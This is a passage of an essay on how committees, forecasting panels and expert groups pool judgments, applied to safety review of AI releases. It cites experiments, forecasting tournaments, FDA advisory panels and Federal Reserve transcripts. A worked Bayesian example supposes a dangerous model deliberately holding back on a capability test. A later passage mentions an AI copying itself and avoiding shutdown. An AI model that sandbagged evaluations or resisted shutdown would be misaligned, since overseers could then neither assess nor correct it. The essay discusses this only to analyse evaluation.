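People pricing a lottery can be far off mainly by paying too much when the chance of winning is small, and by paying too little when it is large. A group that adopts the median price ignores these outliers, so it looks more cautious than its average member in the first case and bolder in the second. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2013), in *How Individual Preferences Get Aggregated in Groups*, found that the median member significantly influenced groups' choices between lotteries. But the median's influence cannot be the whole explanation.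 In another part of their experiment, Baker and colleagues had the same people choose alone, then in a group, then alone again. The groups chose the safer lottery more often than their members had on average, and the discussion affected the members' later private choices.

How a group reaches its decision also affects how much risk it takes, but the effect differs between experiments. Masclet, Colombier and colleagues (2009), in *Group and individual risk preferences*, recruited salaried and self-employed workers as well as students, and had groups vote until they were unanimous. These groups chose safe lotteries more often than individuals did, partly because the less cautious members were more likely to change their votes. However, Morone, Nuzzo and Temerario (2021), in *Decision process and preferences over risk under the "endogenous decision rule"*, cite experiments in which groups that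 had to be unanimous took more risk than individuals, and others in which majority rule made no appreciable difference. *Comparing group and individual choices under risk and ambiguity* also found groups less risk-averse than individuals, but the difference was statistically significant only when groups had to be unanimous and knew the probabilities, which safety reviewers never know exactly.

Bougheas and colleagues suggest that the lottery experiments are consistent with groups being closer to risk neutral than individuals. This fits the results of Baker and colleagues well, but fits less well with those of Shupp and Williams, whose groups offered far less than the expected value of the riskiest lotteries.

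The lottery experiments offer little support for the hope that a committee will be more careful than an executive. In most releases that a company seriously considers, a good outcome is much more likely than a bad one. The most similar lotteries are therefore those with a high chance of winning, and in these, groups were slightly more willing to take risks than individuals. The comparison is loose, because a student could lose at most $20, while a bad release could kill people who had no say in it.

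Groups' prices also varied less than individuals' prices in seven of the nine lotteries in Shupp and Williams, while the mock juries' dollar awards varied more than those of individuals. Each lottery had a maximum prize and an expected value that any member could calculate and explain, but the juries had no such reference point for their awards.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

Group polarization concerns people who start on the same side. In belief polarization, two people or camps move further apart after seeing the same evidence. The classic experiment is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979). They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one concluding that it deters murder and the other that it does not. Both camps found the study that supported their own view more convincing and reported becoming more certain of that view.

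Later experiments mostly failed to find such a split. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People with opposite views generally moved in the same direction, towards the evidence they had read. Lord and his co-authors, by contrast, relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. People who have just criticised an opposing study may feel surer without holding a more extreme position. A company therefore has little reason to expect that test results will usually make its optimists and pessimists disagree more.

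Two reviewers can see the same evidence and change their views in opposite directions without either being irrational. If they disagree only about how likely a model is to be dangerous, Bayes' rule moves them in the same direction, because they multiply different prior odds by the same likelihood ratio. To move in opposite directions, they need different likelihood ratios, one below 1 and one above. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that this can happen when the evidence also depends on another factor about which the two people have different beliefs.

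Suppose that Dana and Eli both put the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%, and the model then gets a low score on a biology test. They agree that 40% of safe models would score that low, as would 10% of dangerous models that tried their best and 90% of dangerous models that deliberately held back. They disagree only about h, the probability that a dangerous model would hold back. The likelihood ratio of the low score is

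$$\frac{0.1(1-h)+0.9h}{0.4}=\frac{0.1+0.8h}{0.4}$$

Dana trusts the test and puts h at 1/8. Eli suspects that the model held back and puts h at 7/8.

| Reviewer | Chance that a dangerous model scores low | Likelihood ratio | Danger before | Danger after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| Eli | 80% | 2 | 20% | 33% |

The same score reassures Dana and alarms Eli, and both have calculated correctly. They disagree about whether such a model would hold back, so they need evidence about that rather than more argument about the score. Both would estimate the danger at 6% if they learned only that the model would not hold back, and at 36% if they learned only that it would.

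Eli's suspicion can justify alarm only if safe models often score higher. Suppose instead that 90% of safe models score low, as on the benchmark that Ana, Ben and Carla knew about. Even if every dangerous model held back and scored low, a low score would be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Eli would then have reason to find the low score much less reassuring, but not to treat it as a warning.

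Before Jern, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) showed in *Diverging Opinions*, using a theoretical model and an experiment, that people's opinions can move apart when they use information on two dimensions to form an opinion on one. In the example, the opinion is about danger, and the information is about both the score and the AI model's effort. Such disagreements can persist even when everyone knows about them, which may partly explain why forecasters of AI risk still disagree.

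Trust in a source can work in the same way. Glaeser and Sunstein explain in *Why Does Balanced News Produce Unbalanced Views?* that a balanced report can push people apart because each side rationally believes the part that fits what it already believes and doubts the rest. A Capabilities Report that presents both sides may therefore deepen disagreement in a divided committee. Reviewers also keep disagreeing if they share only some of what they know. In the simulations of *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023), agents that update by Bayes' rule can end up with scattered beliefs when discussion stops before they all have the same evidence.

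### When a group should become more extreme

If members of a group share independent evidence, the group should usually move further than its average member did, although psychologists have often treated such group polarization as a sign of poor reasoning. *On the relationship between individual and group decisions* (Sobel, 2014) explains this with a group whose members each receive a noisy signal about some quantity. A member with one signal should stay fairly close to what they expected beforehand, but can rely on the signals more after seeing several that agree.

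For example, suppose that five reviewers expect a model to raise novices' success rate at some dangerous task by 10 percentage points, based on earlier models. Each then runs a separate small trial, and all five trials show a gain of 40 points. If the prior expectation and each trial are equally reliable, every reviewer working alone should estimate 25 points, halfway between 10 and 40. Together, they should estimate

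$$\frac{10+5\times 40}{6}=35$$

A group's answer can be higher than any member's and still be correct. *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, by Roux and Sobel, gives conditions under which the decisions of well-informed groups vary more than those of individuals, because the groups rely less on prior expectations and respond more strongly to the evidence in each case.

Better information is a less convincing explanation for why mock juries differ in their awards. It should make a group's decisions differ more from case to case, but not make groups that hear the same case differ more from each other. Jurors' different life experiences may be a kind of private information, but it is hard to believe that they justify such erratic awards.

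Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, likewise accept that polarization can be rational but doubt that it usually is. They describe people as "Credulous Bayesians", who give other people's statements too much weight when the speakers share a source, when the group is very unrepresentative, when people speak to win approval, and when they intend to manipulate. All four situations could occur in a company, and a shared source is almost certain when every reviewer has read the same report.

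To tell a justified shift from conformity, an observer needs to know where the reviewers' estimates came from, as well as what they were before and after the meeting. Sobel proves that almost any combination of individual recommendations and group decisions is rational under some assumption about who knew what. Suppose five reviewers start from odds of danger of 1:4, and each privately learns of a finding with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises their estimate to 33%. How far they should move together depends on how many independent findings lie behind their estimates.

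| Independent findings | Odds of danger | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all five read the same transcript) | 2:4 | 33% |
| 2 | 4:4 | 50% |
| 3 | 8:4 | 67% |
| 5 | 32:4 | 89% |

A committee's shift from 33% to 67% is correct if the reviewers can name three separate findings. If they all read the same transcript, they should have stayed at 33% unless someone pointed out something the others had missed. A company can compare each shift with what the new evidence supports if reviewers record their estimates and sources before they talk.

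The direction of a shift can also help show what caused it. Ana, Ben and Carla all leaned towards release before they met, so group polarization would make them more confident that the model is safe, whereas sharing their findings should raise their risk estimate to 67%. If their estimate after the meeting were 10%, pooled evidence could not explain the shift.

Private estimates after the meeting can reveal members who only went along with the group, as some students did in the experiment by Bougheas and colleagues. But a view that persists in private isn't necessarily justified. Weeks after their discussions, the subjects in the 1962 experiment still favoured more risk, although nobody had given them new facts about the stories.

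## Forecasting teams and expert panels

Forecasting real events is closer to risk review than either mock jury deliberations or urn experiments. Someone forecasting in September whether a prime minister will leave office by January reads contradictory news and can only guess at the likelihood ratios, while the evidence in urn experiments is far tidier than a Capabilities Report. The forecast can be checked in January, just as answers in urn experiments can be checked, but mock jury awards can't be checked because there is no right amount.

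The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It compares the probability of each possible outcome with 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the differences and adds them up. If a forecaster gives the prime minister a 90% chance of leaving, and the prime minister leaves, the score is

$$(0.9-1)^2+(0.1-0)^2=0.02$$

A forecaster who gives a 90% chance that the prime minister will leave scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if the prime minister stays. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying so, 0.50 by saying 90% and 0.60 by claiming certainty.

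A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster who says "30%" every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because the forecast is the same for rainy and dry days.

### Forecasting alone and in teams

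In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency, began a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project won, and it also ran experiments on its own volunteers. It randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that discussed the questions on a website (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Team members each gave their own forecast and did not have to agree. Some people in each condition also took a 45-minute course in probabilistic reasoning.

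In the first year, team members were the most accurate and people working entirely alone were the least. In the second year, the researchers dropped the middle condition and put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five elite teams. The table shows that year's average Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
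|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Working in a team improved untrained volunteers' score in the middle weeks from 0.39 to 0.32. On a yes-or-no question, that is like raising the probability they gave to the actual outcome from 56% to 60%. In the last week, the gain was like raising it from 64% to 72%.

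These are averages of individual scores, so they show that people forecast better in a team than alone, but not that a team's combined forecast beats the combined forecast of the same number of people working independently. The teams also had advantages besides discussion. The researchers taught them to criticise each other constructively and insist on good evidence, and team members attempted fewer questions, so they may have spent longer on each.

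The 60 elite forecasters, whom the project called superforecasters, beat everyone else by a wide margin. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Since none of them worked alone in the second year, nobody knows how much of their success came from working in teams.

Trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone on at least one question with a surprising outcome. The question, from September 2011, asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The teams scored 1.44 and the individuals scored 1.31 (higher is worse), about what they would have got by forecasting 15% and 19% throughout. One event can't show that 15% was unreasonable, but it does show how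 discussion can lead a well-informed group to give a lower probability to an unlikely event that then happens.

Governments have taken up the method. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) mentions a British programme called Cosmic Bazaar and a RAND initiative that advises the US government. It also reports that the Good Judgment Project was more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified material.

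### Why averaged forecasts often need a push

The average of many forecasts is often too close to 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give two causes. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible estimate is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low, so errors pull the mean towards the middle. Using the median avoids this problem. The second cause, which also affects the median, is that forecasters know they are missing information. Someone with one strong clue may say 70% instead of 90%, in case there is evidence on the other side. That is sensible for one person, but it makes the average of a hundred people with different clues too cautious.

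The correction that Baron and colleagues used replaces the average forecast p with

$$t(p)=\frac{p^a}{p^a+(1-p)^a}$$

which raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%. On about 80 questions from the tournament's first year, the best value for the mean forecast was 2.4 among people who rated themselves as relatively expert on the question and 3.1 among the rest. The experts presumably needed less correction because they felt they were missing less. Their score improved from 0.187 to 0.148 and the others' from 0.196 to 0.139, so the less expert group ended up slightly ahead. These gains are a little flattering, because Baron and colleagues chose a to fit the same questions. But Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also found that a formula with one adjustable number beat several widely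 used methods, on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts.

Pushing a combined forecast closer to 0 or 1 is a mistake when the forecasters mostly know the same things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once, so both give a 2/3 probability that it is the two-headed coin. Their combined forecast should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 4/5 if they saw different flips, because each heads doubles the odds, so two heads raise them from 1:1 to 4:1.

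The same paper has a formula for cases in between. Suppose two forecasters each know a fifth of everything relevant. If their knowledge doesn't overlap, their average should typically be moved to about 2.3 times its original distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations on a bell curve. If half of what each knows is shared, the factor is 1.4, and if all of it is shared, the average should stay where it is. Reviewers who have all read the same report are probably nearer to the last case than the tournament's volunteers were.

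### Delphi and the spread of influence

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps. Each expert reads a briefing and independently writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates a summary of where the experts agree and disagree, including the arguments for unusual answers but no names. The experts revise their estimates, and these two steps repeat until the answers settle. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, treat the average of the final-round estimates as the group's judgment.

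Unlike the Good Judgment Project's experiment, research on Delphi compares panels whose members exchange judgments with a statistical combination of separate judgments. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review of the experiments, found that Delphi did better than the statistical combination in 12 studies, worse in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, it did better in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and the review found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. The experiments also often differed from real Delphi studies in the panels' expertise and the feedback they received.

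Delphi panels can become more accurate when people drift towards the middle, if the people who know most move least. This partly answers an old objection that panels converge because of this drift, whether or not anyone has been persuaded. Suppose the right answer is 40 and three people say 40, 60 and 80, so their mean is 60. Each then sees the average of the other two. The person at 40 is confident and doesn't move. The others move halfway towards the average they see, so one stays at 60 and the other drops from 80 to 65. The mean falls to 55.

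Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported in 2017 that this happens in online groups estimating quantities. When influence was spread evenly and each person saw a few others' answers, the groups' averages reliably became more accurate. When one person was at the centre of the network, the groups moved towards that person's answer and were more likely to get worse. A committee is in this position when its chief executive speaks first. In the example, if the first two people saw only the third person's answer and moved halfway towards it, the mean would rise to 70.

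Averaging the results of several separate discussions also limits any one person's influence, and it worked well in the experiment on a large audience. In the version that Joaquin Navajas and co-authors published in 2018, the average of the agreed answers from just four groups of five was more accurate than the crowd's initial average. A company is unlikely to have enough qualified reviewers for many separate panels, but it might have enough for two.

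### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi that allows experts to talk. They first study the material and make private estimates. They then see each other's answers and discuss them with a moderator, who clears up ambiguous wording and brings out evidence but does not try to get them to agree. Finally, they estimate again in private, and the organisers combine the numbers mathematically. The full protocol asks each expert for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth, in that order, because people tend to be overconfident if they start from a best guess.

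In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used the protocol to turn benchmark results into estimates of risk, citing earlier research that found the discussion stage improves accuracy. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating working malware for an attack on a large company. The experts then saw five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark called Cybench. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success with a language model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss and two and a half to revise.

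The experts thought that the models of early 2025 raised the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to do everything on Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. But they disagreed widely. Only seven answered every question, and Murray and colleagues had to discard the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The discussion stage is mainly meant to clear up such misunderstandings, so five minutes was probably too short. Everyone also started from the same figure of 25%, which may have anchored them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, published later in 2025, applies the protocol to whole chains of events between a model's capability and the harm, and also runs a simulated Delphi with language models as the experts.

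### Forecasters disagree about AI, and stay that way

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised it, rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament produced hardly any convergence, according to the Longterm Wiki.

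The institute then tried a more intensive exchange with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Over about eight weeks in 2023, they read, argued and looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. The institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, says the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups moved slightly closer, so this was not belief polarization, but a sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%.

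One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by about one percentage point. They agreed more closely about a longer period and a broader set of harms. The sceptics' median probability that AI would do severe damage to humanity within a thousand years was 30%, and the worried group's was 40%. If people disagree because they have different expectations of the next century, sharing facts won't do much to resolve the disagreement.

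### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these outcomes was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

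Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But individuals did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend, and even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. A review committee might therefore benefit from comparing its predictions about a new model with a simple extrapolation from the last few models.

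Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of expecting too much of AI. In a 2025 trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of the novices who would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

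| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underrated AI on the benchmark questions, but adjusting these numbers upwards on the assumption that they always do so would have made the numbers less accurate. Superforecasters also came closest here, although they had been further off than the experts on AI progress. Neither group seems reliably better at forecasting AI, which is a reason for a panel to include both.

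The trial's results lowered the forecasters' median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. That change implies a likelihood ratio of about 2/3, which seems about right because the percentages work out to so few successes, roughly five people in one group and four in the other. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, but this may partly reflect conformity, since they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

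In an earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities. One of these was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts expected that to take years, but leading models were outscoring expert virologists on the test by 2025. The later panel of 77 still started at 0.3%, not 1.5%. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because the panels had different members and the 1.5% depended on more than one capability. But a company shouldn't assume that reviewers will interpret a test result the way they said they would before seeing it.

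### What panels now say about harm from AI

Recent expert panels have estimated the danger very differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. The experts' mean estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm within five years was at least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk, assuming companies and governments carried on as they were. For dangerous capabilities, the mean estimate was 21.5%, or 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

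*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If one happened, they gave even odds that it would come by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by that year. So these experts gave a probability not much higher than Saeri's panel did, even though Saeri's panel was judging a catastrophe from one kind of risk and these experts were judging a disaster with a threshold of 50 deaths, from any use of AI and over a longer period.

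Differences in method explain some of this. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to something intangible, such as democracy. They also reported means, which a few high estimates can raise well above the median. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. They warned against combining the 18 risks. If each risk had a 10% probability and all were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but the panel never estimated that, and the risks are probably correlated. Saeri and colleagues described their numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

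Forecasts also depend on assumptions about progress. In the institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. The answer to even a simple question can depend on its wording. Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

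Such panels are slow. Lorenz and Fritz note that three Delphi rounds usually take three to four months, while OpenAI settled Astra's case in less than four weeks. To avoid this delay, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models playing different specialists. The two strongest models predicted AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks from other agents' results, with an average error of only about five percentage points. But on two of the benchmarks, the predictions were worthless when the names of the agents and the benchmark were hidden, so the models relied heavily on what they had already learned about each agent. On one benchmark, the errors were largest when the agent was better than all those the models had seen, and a company reviewing its newest model is often in that situation.

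*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants doubted that expert elicitation would work as well for AI as in other fields, because few people understand both AI development and a particular danger, such as biological weapons.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Scores are of very little use for judging forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a deadly epidemic at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without one is 97% by the first forecast and 86% by the second, a ratio of only 1.13. It would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the first forecaster by 10 to 1. The forecasters' Brier scores would differ by only 0.0004 in each of those years.

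In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others, so short-term scores can't be used to settle the argument about long-term risk.

Decisions to hold models back distort the record further. Suppose a reviewer gives each of ten models a 30% chance of causing severe harm, an optimistic colleague gives each 5%, and three of the models would cause such harm. If the company released all ten, the reviewer would score better, with 0.42 against the optimist's 0.55. But if it holds back five, including the three dangerous ones, it can score forecasts only for the five it released, all harmless. The optimist then scores better, with 0.005 against the reviewer's 0.18, even though the reviewer's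 30% matched the share of the ten models that would cause severe harm.

Safeguards cause a similar problem after a release. A year without harm may mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody tried to get past them, or that the model was never capable of much harm. Records of blocked requests can show that somebody tried, but usually not whether they would have succeeded.

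## Records of committees in medicine, central banking and spaceflight

Some committees in other fields have left word-for-word records of how they made decisions with lives or large sums at stake. Their members were experts with careers to protect, working on real cases, so they resemble safety reviewers more than students do. But nobody controlled what each member knew, and the right answer is often still unclear.

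### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. In difficult cases it consults an advisory committee of outside specialists. They usually spend a day hearing from the company and the agency's scientists, discuss the evidence in public and vote on questions such as whether the drug is safe. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, reports that the agency followed 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones.

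Until mid-2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud one after another, giving their reasons as they went. The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, on 30 July according to Urfalino and Costa's *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees* (2010), or on 1 August according to the larger study. In its guidance, the FDA (2008) cited Banerjee's herding model and warned that early votes could create momentum and that comments made during a vote could change how later members understood the question. As political background, Urfalino and Costa describe a 2005 committee that narrowly supported the painkillers Bextra and Vioxx, and on which ten of the 32 members turned out to have financial ties to drug companies. Critics suspected that conformity on the committees helped the industry.

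Unanimous votes became rarer after the change. Urfalino and Costa counted 38 votes by six committees in the two and a half years before it, of which 17 (45%) were unanimous. In the larger study, the unanimous share fell from 45% before the change to 26% after it, or to 32% after adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members.

Experts may vote unanimously because they agree, not because they herd. Urfalino and Costa thought that agreement explained most of the unanimous votes, because even the other votes were seldom close. Newham and Midjord (2018), in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, collected more than ten thousand votes cast under the two procedures. In a revised version, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), they estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. But only 9% of the votes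 cast in turn were herd votes, because this willingness matters only when earlier votes contradict the expert's own view. On a committee of 11, that is about one vote, which rarely changes which side wins but can turn a 10–1 vote into an 11–0 vote, which the FDA is more likely to follow.

Voting simultaneously may also have improved the discussion. Members have less need to question their colleagues beforehand if they know they will hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before voting themselves. After the change, the share of members' questions that were addressed to each other rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members shared speaking time more evenly. The larger study also measured how widely the words in each transcript ranged in meaning. It attributes about half of the drop in unanimity to more varied discussion, and the rest could have been chance. However, the measured change in variety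 was small, about 3% on average along each of 100 dimensions of meaning. Varied vocabulary is also only a rough sign that members are sharing what they alone know.

The same study compared the committees' votes with what happened to 215 drugs that they recommended and the FDA approved. A boxed warning is the strongest safety warning on a drug's label.

| Later event | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
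|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety or lack of effect | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning after approval | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Existing boxed warning strengthened | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they had not become stricter. But there had also been less time for safety problems to emerge with the newer drugs. In a statistical model that adjusted for this, only the fall in first boxed warnings was clearly larger than chance would explain.

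Even that fall may have another cause. The share of these drugs that carried a boxed warning from the start rose from 39% to 53%. Committees may have spotted more risks before approval, but the FDA may also have become more careful after the Vioxx scandal. Every committee changed its procedure at the same time, so there was no comparison group. The FDA was also making other reforms, such as the new draft rules on conflicts of interest described in FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* (2007). No one can count the good drugs that committees wrongly rejected, because few of them reached patients.

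None of this compares committees with individuals. Canen and Iaryczower (2024) come closer in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*. They combined meeting transcripts with a mathematical model of how members learn from each other, and concluded that deliberation makes the committees' decisions significantly more accurate. That conclusion depends on the model, because nobody observed the same committee deciding the same case without discussion.

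FDA committee members vote in secret, then state their votes for the record once everyone has voted. Urfalino and Costa use a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to explain when full secrecy would help. An expert who fears losing work from a company could vote freely, but one who owns the company's shares would still profit from a favourable decision, and secrecy would only hide that conflict from the public. In an AI company, a secret ballot could likewise protect a reviewer from an angry manager, but it would not remove the influence of the reviewer's own shares.

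The FDA held seven advisory committee meetings in 2025, compared with 22 in the same period of 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*. The agency went against three of the seven recommendations, up from 16% between 2020 and 2024, as McKenzie (2026) reports in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports that George Tidmarsh, an FDA official, called meetings on individual drugs redundant because the agency was now publishing its review letters. Those letters come out after the decision, and Robert Califf, a former commissioner, objected that FDA staff benefit from hearing other experts before they decide.

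FDA advisory committee meetings resumed on 30 April 2026, according to BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, and a new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, made them routine again. On 29 July a panel voted against a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The next day another panel backed a melanoma drug despite concerns from the agency's scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). In September the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new members, but in December the agency changed its acting commissioner again. Committees that only advise, including a company's review committee when executives make the final decision, depend on whoever is in charge wanting their advice.

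### Published transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. For years its staff had taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members did not know that the staff also kept transcripts. The transcripts' existence became public in October 1993, under pressure from Congress, and the Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Members then knew that outsiders would eventually read everything they said.

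The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used this change in a 2018 study. They expected publication to have two opposite effects. Members might prepare better to avoid looking ignorant, which the economists call discipline, or they might avoid saying anything that could look foolish, which the economists call conformity. Both effects should be strongest among newer members, who still had reputations to make, so the economists compared how much newer and experienced members changed after 1993. If newer members cited 30% more data and experienced members 10% more, for example, the economists would attribute the 20-point difference to newer members' greater concern for their reputations. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as the state of the economy.

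"Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC" used an algorithm to sort by topic what members of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee said before and after they learned, in 1993, that transcripts of their meetings would be published. Afterward, newer members covered more topics and referred to data more often when the committee discussed the state of the economy, which they had time to prepare for. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, members had to react to each other. Newer members joined in less there, and their topics became more like those of the chairman, Alan Greenspan. An earlier study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage also found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals.

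To judge which effect was larger, Hansen and his co-authors measured whether other members later discussed the topics a member had raised. Newer members became more influential after 1993, including on Greenspan, so the economists concluded that discipline probably outweighed conformity. But influential members can still be wrong, and the study did not test whether interest-rate decisions improved. By contrast, Blinder and Morgan and the Bank of England's economists scored every decision in their laboratory games.

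An AI company that keeps full records of its reviews may see a similar split. Reviewers would have a reason to read the Capabilities Report carefully, but a junior reviewer who thinks a model "feels wrong" and can't explain why might hesitate to say so on the record. The effect would also depend on who reads the record. Federal Reserve members expected historians and journalists to read theirs, while a company's employees may worry more about their own executives.

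### The same grant applications in several panels

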